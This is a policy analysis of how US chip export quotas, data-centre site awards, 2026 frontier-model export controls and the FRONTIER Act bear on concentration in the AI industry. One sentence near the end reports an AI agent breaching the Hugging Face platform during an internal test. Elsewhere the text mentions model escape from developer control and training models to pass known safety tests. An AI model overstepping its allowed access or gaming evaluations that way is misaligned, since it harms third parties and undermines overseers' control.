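The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last full week of the Biden administration. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with a long list of exceptions. It also restricted exports of the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful closed models. This kind of control returned in 2026 with the export restrictions on Anthropic's models.

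BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could ship chips among these countries without a quota. BIS would normally refuse a licence to ship chips to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. The quotas applied to every other country, such as India, Malaysia and Singapore.

The quotas counted computing power, not chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) explain in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that computing power was calculated as a chip's advertised speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. The table converts the limits in the rule's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), into numbers of H100s.

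| Route into a country in the middle group | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Almost any buyer | About 1,700 chips a year for each corporate group |
| Country quota | Buyers without special status | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025–27, shared by all of them |
| National status | Companies that BIS approved for one country | About 40,000 chips per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
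| Universal status | Companies from the United States and the 18 allies that BIS approved worldwide | No fixed number, but three percentage ceilings |

A government could double its country's quota by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Small orders and the chips of companies with special status did not count towards the quota.

The three ceilings on companies with universal status were percentages of the computing power they already owned. Such a company could place no more than 25 per cent of it outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS would add up the chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, using reports they would file every six months.

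### A large and a small operator under the same percentages

Suppose two American operators have universal status. One owns 1,000,000 chips and the other 100,000, all equally powerful.

| | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Most it may place outside the United States | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Most it may place outside the United States and its 18 allies | 250,000 | 25,000 |
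| Most it may place in Malaysia | 70,000 | 7,000 |

Each operator needs at least four countries in the middle group to use its full 25 per cent, because three countries at 7 per cent come to only 21. The rule spreads each company's chips across several countries but does not prevent a few companies from holding most of the chips. The large operator could grow to five million chips without breaching any ceiling, provided it installed enough of them in the right places, and it could then have 350,000 in Malaysia.

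The percentage limits could even help the largest owner win the best sites. If the best site in Malaysia has enough power for 50,000 chips, the large operator can take the whole site and still have room under its limit for 20,000 more. The small operator would need to own about 714,000 chips worldwide, more than seven times its present number, to fill the site.

The limit also gives companies a small incentive to merge. If the large operator has reached its limit in Malaysia, buying a rival whose 100,000 chips are all in the United States would raise that limit by 7,000 chips. Under a fixed limit of 70,000 chips per company, the purchase would not change how many chips it could have there.

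The deposit ceiling for American banks is also a percentage, but of all deposits in the country, so it affects only the largest banks. The Diffusion Rule's 7 per cent is a share of the company's own chips, so it applies equally to companies of every size and lets the largest one place the most chips in a country. A government that wanted to limit concentration in Malaysia would have to set the ceiling as a share of all advanced chips in Malaysia.

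National status makes the comparison less one-sided, because its limit is a fixed number. By 2027 the small operator could in principle have installed 320,000 chips in Malaysia under this status, far more than the 70,000 that universal status would allow its larger rival. The fixed limit is higher for any company with fewer than about 4.6 million chips. But a company with national status needed a separate authorisation for each country, might have to wait for an agreement between the two governments, and had to give BIS a list of its customers. A company with universal status could move into a new country by notifying BIS in advance. It could therefore expand faster and more freely, which matters a good deal in an industry where companies compete to build first.

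### Who would get the country quota

A quota of 50,000 chips creates the kind of scarcity that led the FCC to hold hearings and auctions, but BIS planned neither. It would presume approval for each application until a country reached its quota and then refuse the rest, so the chips would go to whoever applied first. The rule did not limit the share of a country's quota that one buyer could take.

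Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance by buying about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, an investment of around $1 billion. A local competitor that needed another year to raise money would find none of the allowance left. BIS could have prevented this by capping each buyer's share or reserving some of the allowance for companies that had not yet bought any chips.

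The exception for small orders gave other buyers some protection. These orders did not count towards the quota, so a university or start-up could still buy up to 1,700 chips a year after a large buyer had used the quota up. The White House claimed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below this level. That may be true of the number of orders, but a company can't compete at the frontier with 1,700 chips, so the exception protected users of AI more than potential rivals of the largest developers.

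The fixed limits would also have become tighter in practice. A country's quota was worth about 50,000 H100s but only 13,000 GB300s, because each GB300 has nearly four times the computing power. As developers everywhere moved to faster chips, a country with a fixed quota would have fallen further behind. Approved companies would have avoided this problem because their ceilings were percentages, so a company that upgraded all its chips would have raised its total and its foreign allowance together. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the combination of relative shares and absolute caps as the rule's main means of control.

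### The charge of regulatory capture

Patel and colleagues argued that the rule was "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They expected these companies to obtain universal status without much difficulty, and their data showed that the major American cloud firms already kept well over half their computing power at home. The 50 per cent ceiling on computing power abroad would therefore not constrain most of them. Cloud companies based in the middle group of countries could not get universal status, so they would have to share the country quota or apply for national status.

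Patel and colleagues thought total chip sales might not fall much. They expected major American cloud firms to become the buyers instead, taking over projects that local companies had planned in places such as Johor, Malaysia. If they were right, the rule meant to control the location of chips would also have increased concentration among their owners.

However, the rule did not favour every large American company. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it up to the limit, and Oracle was far over the limits. Patel and colleagues expected the larger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to keep expanding in allied countries. The main losers would have been companies from outside the allied group and American firms that had built too much abroad.

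"Capture" also implies that the companies shaped the rule to suit themselves, but Patel and colleagues show only who stood to gain from it. A rule can favour large firms because its drafters wanted operators with strong security and a long record, and those operators happened to be large. The security requirements, which covered guards, staff vetting, supply chains and an annual outside audit, favoured large firms whatever their origin. If meeting them cost each operator $20 million a year, the large operator in the earlier example would pay $20 per chip and the small one $200.

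### The sponsors' reasons

The White House said the rule was mainly meant to stop adversaries from using American chips to develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance, and to ensure that the world's AI ran on American technology. It defended universal status as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home".

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that operators tend to build data centres where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer incentives. Some of those places may not be reliably aligned with the United States or easy to protect from Chinese influence. A company choosing a site would not bear the consequences of that risk, which is a reasonable argument for limiting where it can build, even if the company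 is entirely trustworthy.

Outside analysts saw further aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the rule as an attempt to turn chip sales into diplomatic leverage, because a country could get a larger quota in return for concessions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that one purpose was to concentrate the training of large models in the United States and among trustworthy partners.

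Rhodium reads the ceilings as a policy of concentration by country. BIS set a minimum share of 50 per cent for American companies, whereas a regulator concerned about dependence on one place would have set a maximum share for the United States. None of these reasons depends on having many owners. Some favour having few, because BIS could inspect a few large operators more easily than hundreds of small ones.

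### Withdrawal without repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) that the decision followed complaints from the technology industry and foreign governments.

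Companies in the industry had different interests. A chipmaker such as Nvidia loses sales under an effective quota, while a cloud company with universal status might gain from one that holds back its competitors. The rule was dropped even though SemiAnalysis believed it favoured three of the largest companies in the world.

In April 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended keeping cap-like limits on countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while making small orders easy everywhere. This would have removed most of the administrative burden and applied the limits only to countries that the government had a specific reason to restrict.

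BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule but did not complete the formal steps to repeal it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but that the order not to enforce was a rule covered by the Congressional Review Act. The quotas remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

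BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had promised "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

The rule therefore never limited anyone, so nobody can test SemiAnalysis's predictions against what happened. Ending the bank deposit ceiling would take a vote in Congress, but ending the chip quotas did not. One administration issued the quotas as a regulation, and the next announced in a press release that it would not enforce them. A company deciding where to put a data centre that will operate for 20 years could not have relied on either decision.

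### Sales to China as a share of American sales

In January 2026 BIS introduced a different kind of volume limit for China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced AI chips, but now it would consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. One condition was that the total computing power of a product shipped to China could not exceed half of the total the seller shipped to US customers.

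A chipmaker can send China up to half as many of a certain chip as it sells to American customers, so a company that sells 600,000 at home can send 300,000, and one that sells 60,000 can send 30,000. As with the Diffusion Rule, the limit is a percentage of the company's own business, so the leading seller gets the largest allowance. The ratio also doesn't restrict how the chips are divided among buyers, so one Chinese company could take all 300,000 if BIS approved the licences.

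The condition is meant to keep American customers from going short while their supplier sells abroad. BIS also required exporters to show that US supply was sufficient. These conditions give American buyers as a group priority over Chinese buyers, but they do not help a small American developer get chips ahead of a large one that has ordered a year's production in advance.

Congress considered a stronger form of priority in the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to countries such as China. Negotiators left the act out of the final law that December. This right of first refusal would have made more chips available in the United States, but unless Congress had added a further test, it would not have taken into account how many chips each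 American buyer already held.

### Federal land and Executive Order 14141

The Biden administration included competition among AI companies in its plan for data-centre sites. On 14 January 2025, a day after the Diffusion Rule took effect, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three suitable sites on federal land, if possible. The departments would then invite proposals to lease the land, compare them, and announce winners by the end of June. The winners would pay for the data centres and for enough new clean power to run them.

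This was comparative licensing as the FCC had practised it, with at least 15 specific criteria and room for any others that served national security or the public interest. Several provisions dealt with concentration.

| Provision | What the departments had to do |
|---|---|
| Advice on competition | Consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect the structure of the AI market, with the FTC's chair invited to take part |
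| Place for small firms | Choose at least one proposal from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied |
| Effect on the market | Consider whether choosing an applicant would help a competitive AI industry to emerge |
| Sites already awarded | Consider whether the applicant had won, or was winning, another federal site in the same process |
| Spare capacity | Require plans to offer compute that was not in use for frontier training to start-ups and small firms on equal terms |

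The order set aside a site for small firms conditionally, since a consortium could count on one only if the departments found six sites and leased each to a different winner. The other provisions were a weak preference for diversification and a condition on conduct. Nearly all of these provisions applied only where the departments judged that they would promote national defence or the public interest, so officials could have ignored them without breaking the order.

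The criterion on sites already awarded counted only federal sites, not private data centres. If one applicant owned 40 private data centres and no federal site, and another was a young company whose only data centre would be on a federal site it had won a week earlier, the criterion would count only the young company's site. The departments could still have considered the larger company's size under the broader criterion on a competitive market, but the order did not specify how to weigh the two criteria. It also did not specify that an earlier award should count against an applicant, though this is the natural reading.

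Other criteria favoured incumbents. The departments had to consider an applicant's financing, engineering skill, experience with comparable construction projects and record in obtaining permits. As in the *Farragut* case, an applicant's experience could easily have outweighed any objection to its holdings. Applicants would also have had no more than 30 days to submit plans for construction, finance, security and training, which is much easier for a company that already has such plans. The order did offer technical help to smaller applicants.

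The departments would also have needed an attribution rule for the consortium. The order measured size by market value, revenue "or similar characteristics" and gave no threshold. It allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it. Two small firms could therefore have won the lease with money from a large cloud company, which would then have run the site and used most of the chips. DISH financed two small bidders for mobile spectrum in a similar way. Winners had to report their investors, but the purpose was to help the government look for threats to national security.

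Biden promised small firms more access to compute than his executive order required. In his *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he announced that some of the new capacity would "be committed for use by small businesses and startups". The order called only for plans from operators, and only for compute they had not dedicated to frontier training or allocated elsewhere, so an operator that trained models on every chip would have had nothing to offer. A fixed share, such as 5 per cent of the site's computing hours, would have been easier to check.

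President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, about three weeks after the deadline for naming winners. The administration's *AI Action Plan* page lists the replacement, Executive Order 14318, as "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure".

The new order shortens environmental reviews and permitting for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new electrical load. It preserves some competition by directing the Defense Department to lease suitable land competitively. But it drops the site reserved for small firms, the advice on market structure and the criterion on sites already awarded. The 100 MW threshold also means that the quickest permits go to projects that only well-financed companies can build. The order is a sensible way to build a lot of capacity soon, and a large national supply may help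 small developers more than one reserved site would. However, it leaves the question of who owns that capacity to antitrust law.

### Singapore's awards of data-centre capacity

Physical scarcity limits data centres in Singapore, which has little land and imports most of its energy. By 2020 they used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. When it was ready to allow some growth, it had to choose among applicants, because companies wanted far more capacity than it would permit.

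Singapore's Economic Development Board and Infocomm Media Development Authority opened a pilot competition in July 2022 for about 60 MW of data-centre capacity. They asked for very efficient buildings and for projects that would strengthen the country's economy and its position as a regional hub, rather than selling the capacity to the highest bidder. They set an exact limit for efficiency: for every unit of electricity that reached the computers, a data centre could use no more than 0.3 units for cooling and everything else. The economic benefits were much harder to compare, so the agencies kept wide discretion.

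The agencies received more than 20 proposals. In July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW, more than they had planned, to four applicants.

| Winner | Position before the award |
|---|---|
| Equinix | An American company that already ran several data centres in Singapore and rented space to many customers |
| Microsoft | One of the largest cloud companies in the world, already present in Singapore |
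| AirTrunk and ByteDance | A joint bid by an Australian data-centre operator and the Chinese owner of TikTok |
| GDS | A Chinese operator that was new to the Singapore market |

The results suggest that the agencies did not treat existing holdings as a serious disadvantage. Under the FCC's 1965 criteria, GDS would have received a clear preference over Equinix, and Microsoft would have had to explain its holdings worldwide. In Singapore, a large company's customers, cables and other investments were more likely to help it, since they made its promises of economic benefit more credible. But dividing the capacity among four winners prevented any one company from taking all of it.

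The list also shows why a limit on holdings would be hard to write for data centres. Equinix's 20 MW could serve dozens of separate companies, while a similar amount built for ByteDance might serve one. A rule that attributed capacity to its owner would treat the two as equal. A rule based on use would assign Equinix's capacity to its customers, who change from year to year. Separating cloud firms from AI developers would raise the same problem.

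In December 2025 the agencies opened a second competition, for at least 200 MW, with applications due by the end of March 2026. They tightened the efficiency test from 0.3 to 0.25 units and required applicants to obtain at least half of their electricity from approved green sources. They again sought efficient buildings and benefits to the economy.

A diversification preference in these competitions would have changed ownership only slowly. Singapore had about 1,400 MW of data centres when the agencies started to award new capacity. If newcomers had won all the capacity in the first round, they would have held about 5 per cent of the total, and another 200 MW would bring their share to about a sixth. Singapore could change ownership faster only by also applying the preference to existing data centres, which would mean taking capacity from companies that had built under the old rules.

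## United States controls on frontier model releases in 2026

BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule before the rule's controls on model weights had restricted anyone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models again, and this time Anthropic had to withdraw two models from public use. Officials then influenced the release of a rival's model, using criteria they have not published. Congress is considering several bills that would establish federal oversight of frontier AI in law. The most detailed bill classifies developers by size, but not to limit concentration.

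### From voluntary review to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit their models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing the models. The review was formally voluntary, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as a greater intervention in the AI industry than any before it.

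Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a second Anthropic model, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to end public access to both. A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

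In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Forkast reports that the administration has signalled this exclusion could change as the technology advances.

### Whether the reviews amount to licensing

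The administration describes the framework as voluntary. The June order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it, and that these powers together have the same effect as a licence. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and to the lack of limits on the president's discretion.

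The export controls do not strictly contradict the order's disclaimer, although the think tank also sees a stark contradiction. The disclaimer concerns only what the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used its separate export powers. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate would care more about what the government can do to it than about which law the government uses.

No law barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, so the argument that the system amounts to licensing depends on the threat of export controls. The evidence so far comes from two companies. One company's models were unavailable to the public for less than three weeks, and the other company waited 12 days for clearance. These cases show that the government can delay a release, but not that every developer now needs its approval.

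### What unpublished criteria mean for competition

Suppose two developers finish equally capable models in the same week. The government clears one in 12 days, as it did GPT-5.6, and the other in 60. If each model would earn $20 million a day, the second developer loses $960 million during the extra 48 days, and some of its customers may sign long contracts with its rival. If the criteria are secret, the second developer can't tell whether it waited longer because its model was more dangerous or because its rival had better connections.

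After the action against Anthropic, lawmakers wrote a letter asking what "principled distinctions, if any" the Commerce Department was drawing among advanced models, and how developers could tell whether their own models might face similar restrictions. The Washington Post, which quoted the letter, noted that OpenAI also had a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Several Democrats told CyberScoop that they suspected other motives for the controls, and Senator Angus King, an independent, said he would need to be convinced that the order was a legitimate national security measure. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the restrictions. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model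 from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested.

Secret criteria are likely to favour established developers even if officials are fair, because a company that has been through several reviews can work out roughly what the reviewers want, while a newcomer has to guess. Early access also gives software companies on the list of trusted partners an advantage, since they can build products on a new model weeks before their competitors.

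It is reasonable to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them, and a published list of dangerous capabilities might help attackers. But this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or the grounds for refusal. The government could also state whether it considers an applicant's market position. At present, officials could favour a small developer to increase competition, or a large one because they trust it, without outsiders knowing. Susan Bechtel was able to challenge the FCC's preference for owner-managers because the agency had published it and had to defend it in court.

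The reported exclusion of open-weight models also affects competition, since a developer that publishes its weights would avoid the review. This could help smaller companies that release open models, although it has little to do with safety. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards after release.

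### The size tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. By September it had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides their developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

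| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months, including affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use; disclose its main owners |
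| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. One that has spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion is therefore large but not very large, while one with the same spending but only $40 million in revenue is in the lowest tier. A company could build one of the most advanced models before it had the revenue to count as large, although Obernolte's office says the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

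An under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Under the Eighth Circuit's reading of the law, the FCC's periodic reviews of its broadcast limits also work in only one direction. Some increases would make sense as training costs and prices rise. But if cheaper methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power, lowering the thresholds would require a new law.

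### Emergency orders

The bill does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed on a new finding. The secretary would have to give written reasons and publish each final order, with redactions where necessary.

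This would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department again used export controls for that reason, the developer could ask a court to declare them unenforceable. But the department could argue that it was acting for a different reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign government.

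The developer would get a hearing on a provisional order, but the courts could normally review it only after a final order. The secretary could therefore keep a model off the market, without a judge considering the evidence, for longer than the Anthropic controls lasted. A rival's model would remain on sale during that time. The requirement to give reasons would at least make it easier to see whether the secretary treated similar models alike.

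### What the bill requires about ownership

The bill sets no limit on a developer's models, market share, compute or other assets, and it does not let officials refuse anything because of these holdings.

The bill's strictest ownership provision is a disclosure rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee every year. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50 per cent or more. The requirement resembles a licence because operating without a current statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day, but the bill does not let officials reject a truthful and complete statement because of who the owners are.

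If a cloud company owned 30 per cent of a private AI developer, the developer would have to disclose this stake, but not the cloud company's data centres or its stakes in other developers. If the developer listed its shares on a stock exchange and the stake stayed the same, it would no longer have to name the cloud company. An agency enforcing a cross-ownership rule would need to know who the investor was and what else it owned.

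The attribution rule for the size tiers also depends on control, so the same 30 per cent stake would add the cloud company's revenue to the developer's only if it brought control. The bill defines an affiliate as a company connected to another by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition may not cover a subsidiary that a company owns directly.

The only restriction on cross-ownership concerns auditors. A large developer may not hire an auditor for its yearly compliance audit if either has a financial interest in the other. This rule protects the audit's independence and does not limit how much of the AI industry the developer can own.

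### Using size to impose duties or to refuse a licence

Under the bill, a developer that had already spent more than $10 billion would have to hire a verification organisation if its revenue over 36 months rose from $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion. It would generally have 90 days to do so, and it could keep growing. If a licence used the same revenue figure as a ceiling, the regulator would refuse the developer's next model until the developer sold part of its business or its revenue fell.

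A crude measure of size is more acceptable when it only triggers duties than when it can lead to a refusal. If the regulator wrongly classes a developer as very large, the developer pays for an unnecessary assessment. A wrong refusal could block a whole generation of its models, so the developer would have far more reason to dispute what counted as revenue and which companies were its affiliates.

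A fixed amount can trigger safety duties, because a model may be just as dangerous whether its developer has one competitor or twenty, but a concentration limit has to depend on the rest of the market. Suppose three developers each earn $6 billion over three years, and all have spent enough to count as very large. If one later earns $60 billion while the others stay at $6 billion, the bill would impose the same duties on all three as before, although the largest would now have 83 per cent of their combined revenue.

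Duties can still affect competition, as the Diffusion Rule's security requirements would have done. The tiers spare small developers the cost of a full assessment. But if a full assessment cost $50 million a year, it would take about 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above the $5 billion threshold, and less than 0.2 per cent for one earning $30 billion a year.

### Licences for the assessors

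The bill would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess very large developers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests, methods and staff that the under secretary finds adequate. An IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It could not itself block a model, but would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

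Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, wants a competitive market of assessors who are accountable for real-world outcomes. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill lets assessors improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. There is no cap on the number of licences, so a new independent verification organisation (IVO) would not have to wait for an existing one to leave.

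This market would be small even if it were competitive. If five very large developers each hired a different IVO at the same fee, the market would still count as highly concentrated, with an HHI of 2,000. If one IVO had three of the clients and another had two, the index would be 5,200. An IVO with three clients might hesitate to criticise one that provided a third of its income.

With few assessors, several developers would also rely on the same tests, so an IVO that overlooked a dangerous capability in one model might overlook it in all the others. But having more assessors is not always better, because each developer chooses its own and could look for the most lenient. To discourage this, the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This penalty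 would apply only after something had gone wrong. The threat of losing the licence matters more because IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

The GAO, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what barriers kept others out and how independent they were of the AI industry. The GAO would have to recommend changes to protect their independence, but the bill does not require recommendations about competition. It also does not cap an IVO's market share or require any action if only one firm gets a licence. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with spare capacity was licensed, even if no second one had appeared.

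### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which could include agreements between competing developers to share safety research or delay a model. Lawfare lists development pauses and common safety standards among the kinds of cooperation that could raise antitrust questions. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation on security because of antitrust risk.

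A bill introduced in the House in July would clarify how antitrust law applies when developers share information about the risks of frontier models. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors from both parties, and AIP also lists a Senate version. Agreeing to slow down is a broader matter than sharing information, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

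In September Amodei argued that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Amodei also called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety measures. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest developers.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026), a conservative site, reproduced. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by any reasonable measure, and that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and customers' demand for reliable models already gave them good commercial reasons to be careful.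 He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Sacks is right that either company could slow down alone, but he says little about what would happen to a company that did. Suppose a developer that pauses alone for six months loses a fifth of its customers to its rival, while neither loses customers if both pause. Each might then be willing to pause only if the other did. Sacks suggested that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". That would be an agreement between competitors, which Felstead thought antitrust law might prevent.

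His suspicion of such an agreement is still reasonable. Two companies that agree to delay better models also spare themselves the cost of competing to release them, while customers wait. A waiver could limit this danger by covering only specified safety measures, excluding prices and customers, and ending after a fixed period. It would also need an outside body to check that the delay was necessary. Smaller developers could reasonably object if the two leaders wrote standards that everyone else had to meet.

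The number of leading developers was in dispute. In March Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Six months later Sacks counted two. Baasch pointed to the frequent changes of leader on benchmarks, while Sacks cited market share, revenue growth and capability. Townhall supported Sacks but, in the same article, called AI one of the most competitive sectors in the country. With equal shares, the HHI would be two and a half times as high on Sacks's count as on Baasch's, so a concentration limit written in 2026 would first have had to define the market.

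### A safe harbour in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft or copying of their models. In return, developers would release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, which would help competitors. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

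Any company with suitable servers could then offer the released model to customers, and competition among them would push its price towards the cost of computing. The think tank also wants to reduce the use of Chinese open models, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the Hugging Face platform in the year to February 2026. American models accounted for 36.5 per cent.

The exchange would make antitrust protection conditional on a developer's conduct, without limiting what the developer owns. A developer that did not need the protection could keep all its models closed. Others would weigh the value of cooperating against the revenue they would lose by giving customers a cheaper alternative. Because the leading models could remain closed, the policy would increase competition among older or less capable models and might leave the same two companies in the lead.

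The release schedule would be difficult to set. The best open Chinese models were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cybersecurity tasks, according to UK AI Security Institute figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. An American model released two years after its closed version would probably attract few users, but one released after three months might still be dangerous. The think tank accepts that the range of models both useful and safe enough to release may be narrow. Unlike most conduct conditions, which a regulator can tighten later, a release can't be reversed once thousands of people have downloaded the model weights.

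### The bills at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI had disclosed in July that an agent built on its models had breached the Hugging Face platform during an internal test. By 17 September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a possible December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

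Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan was then revising the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Her version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns ownership.

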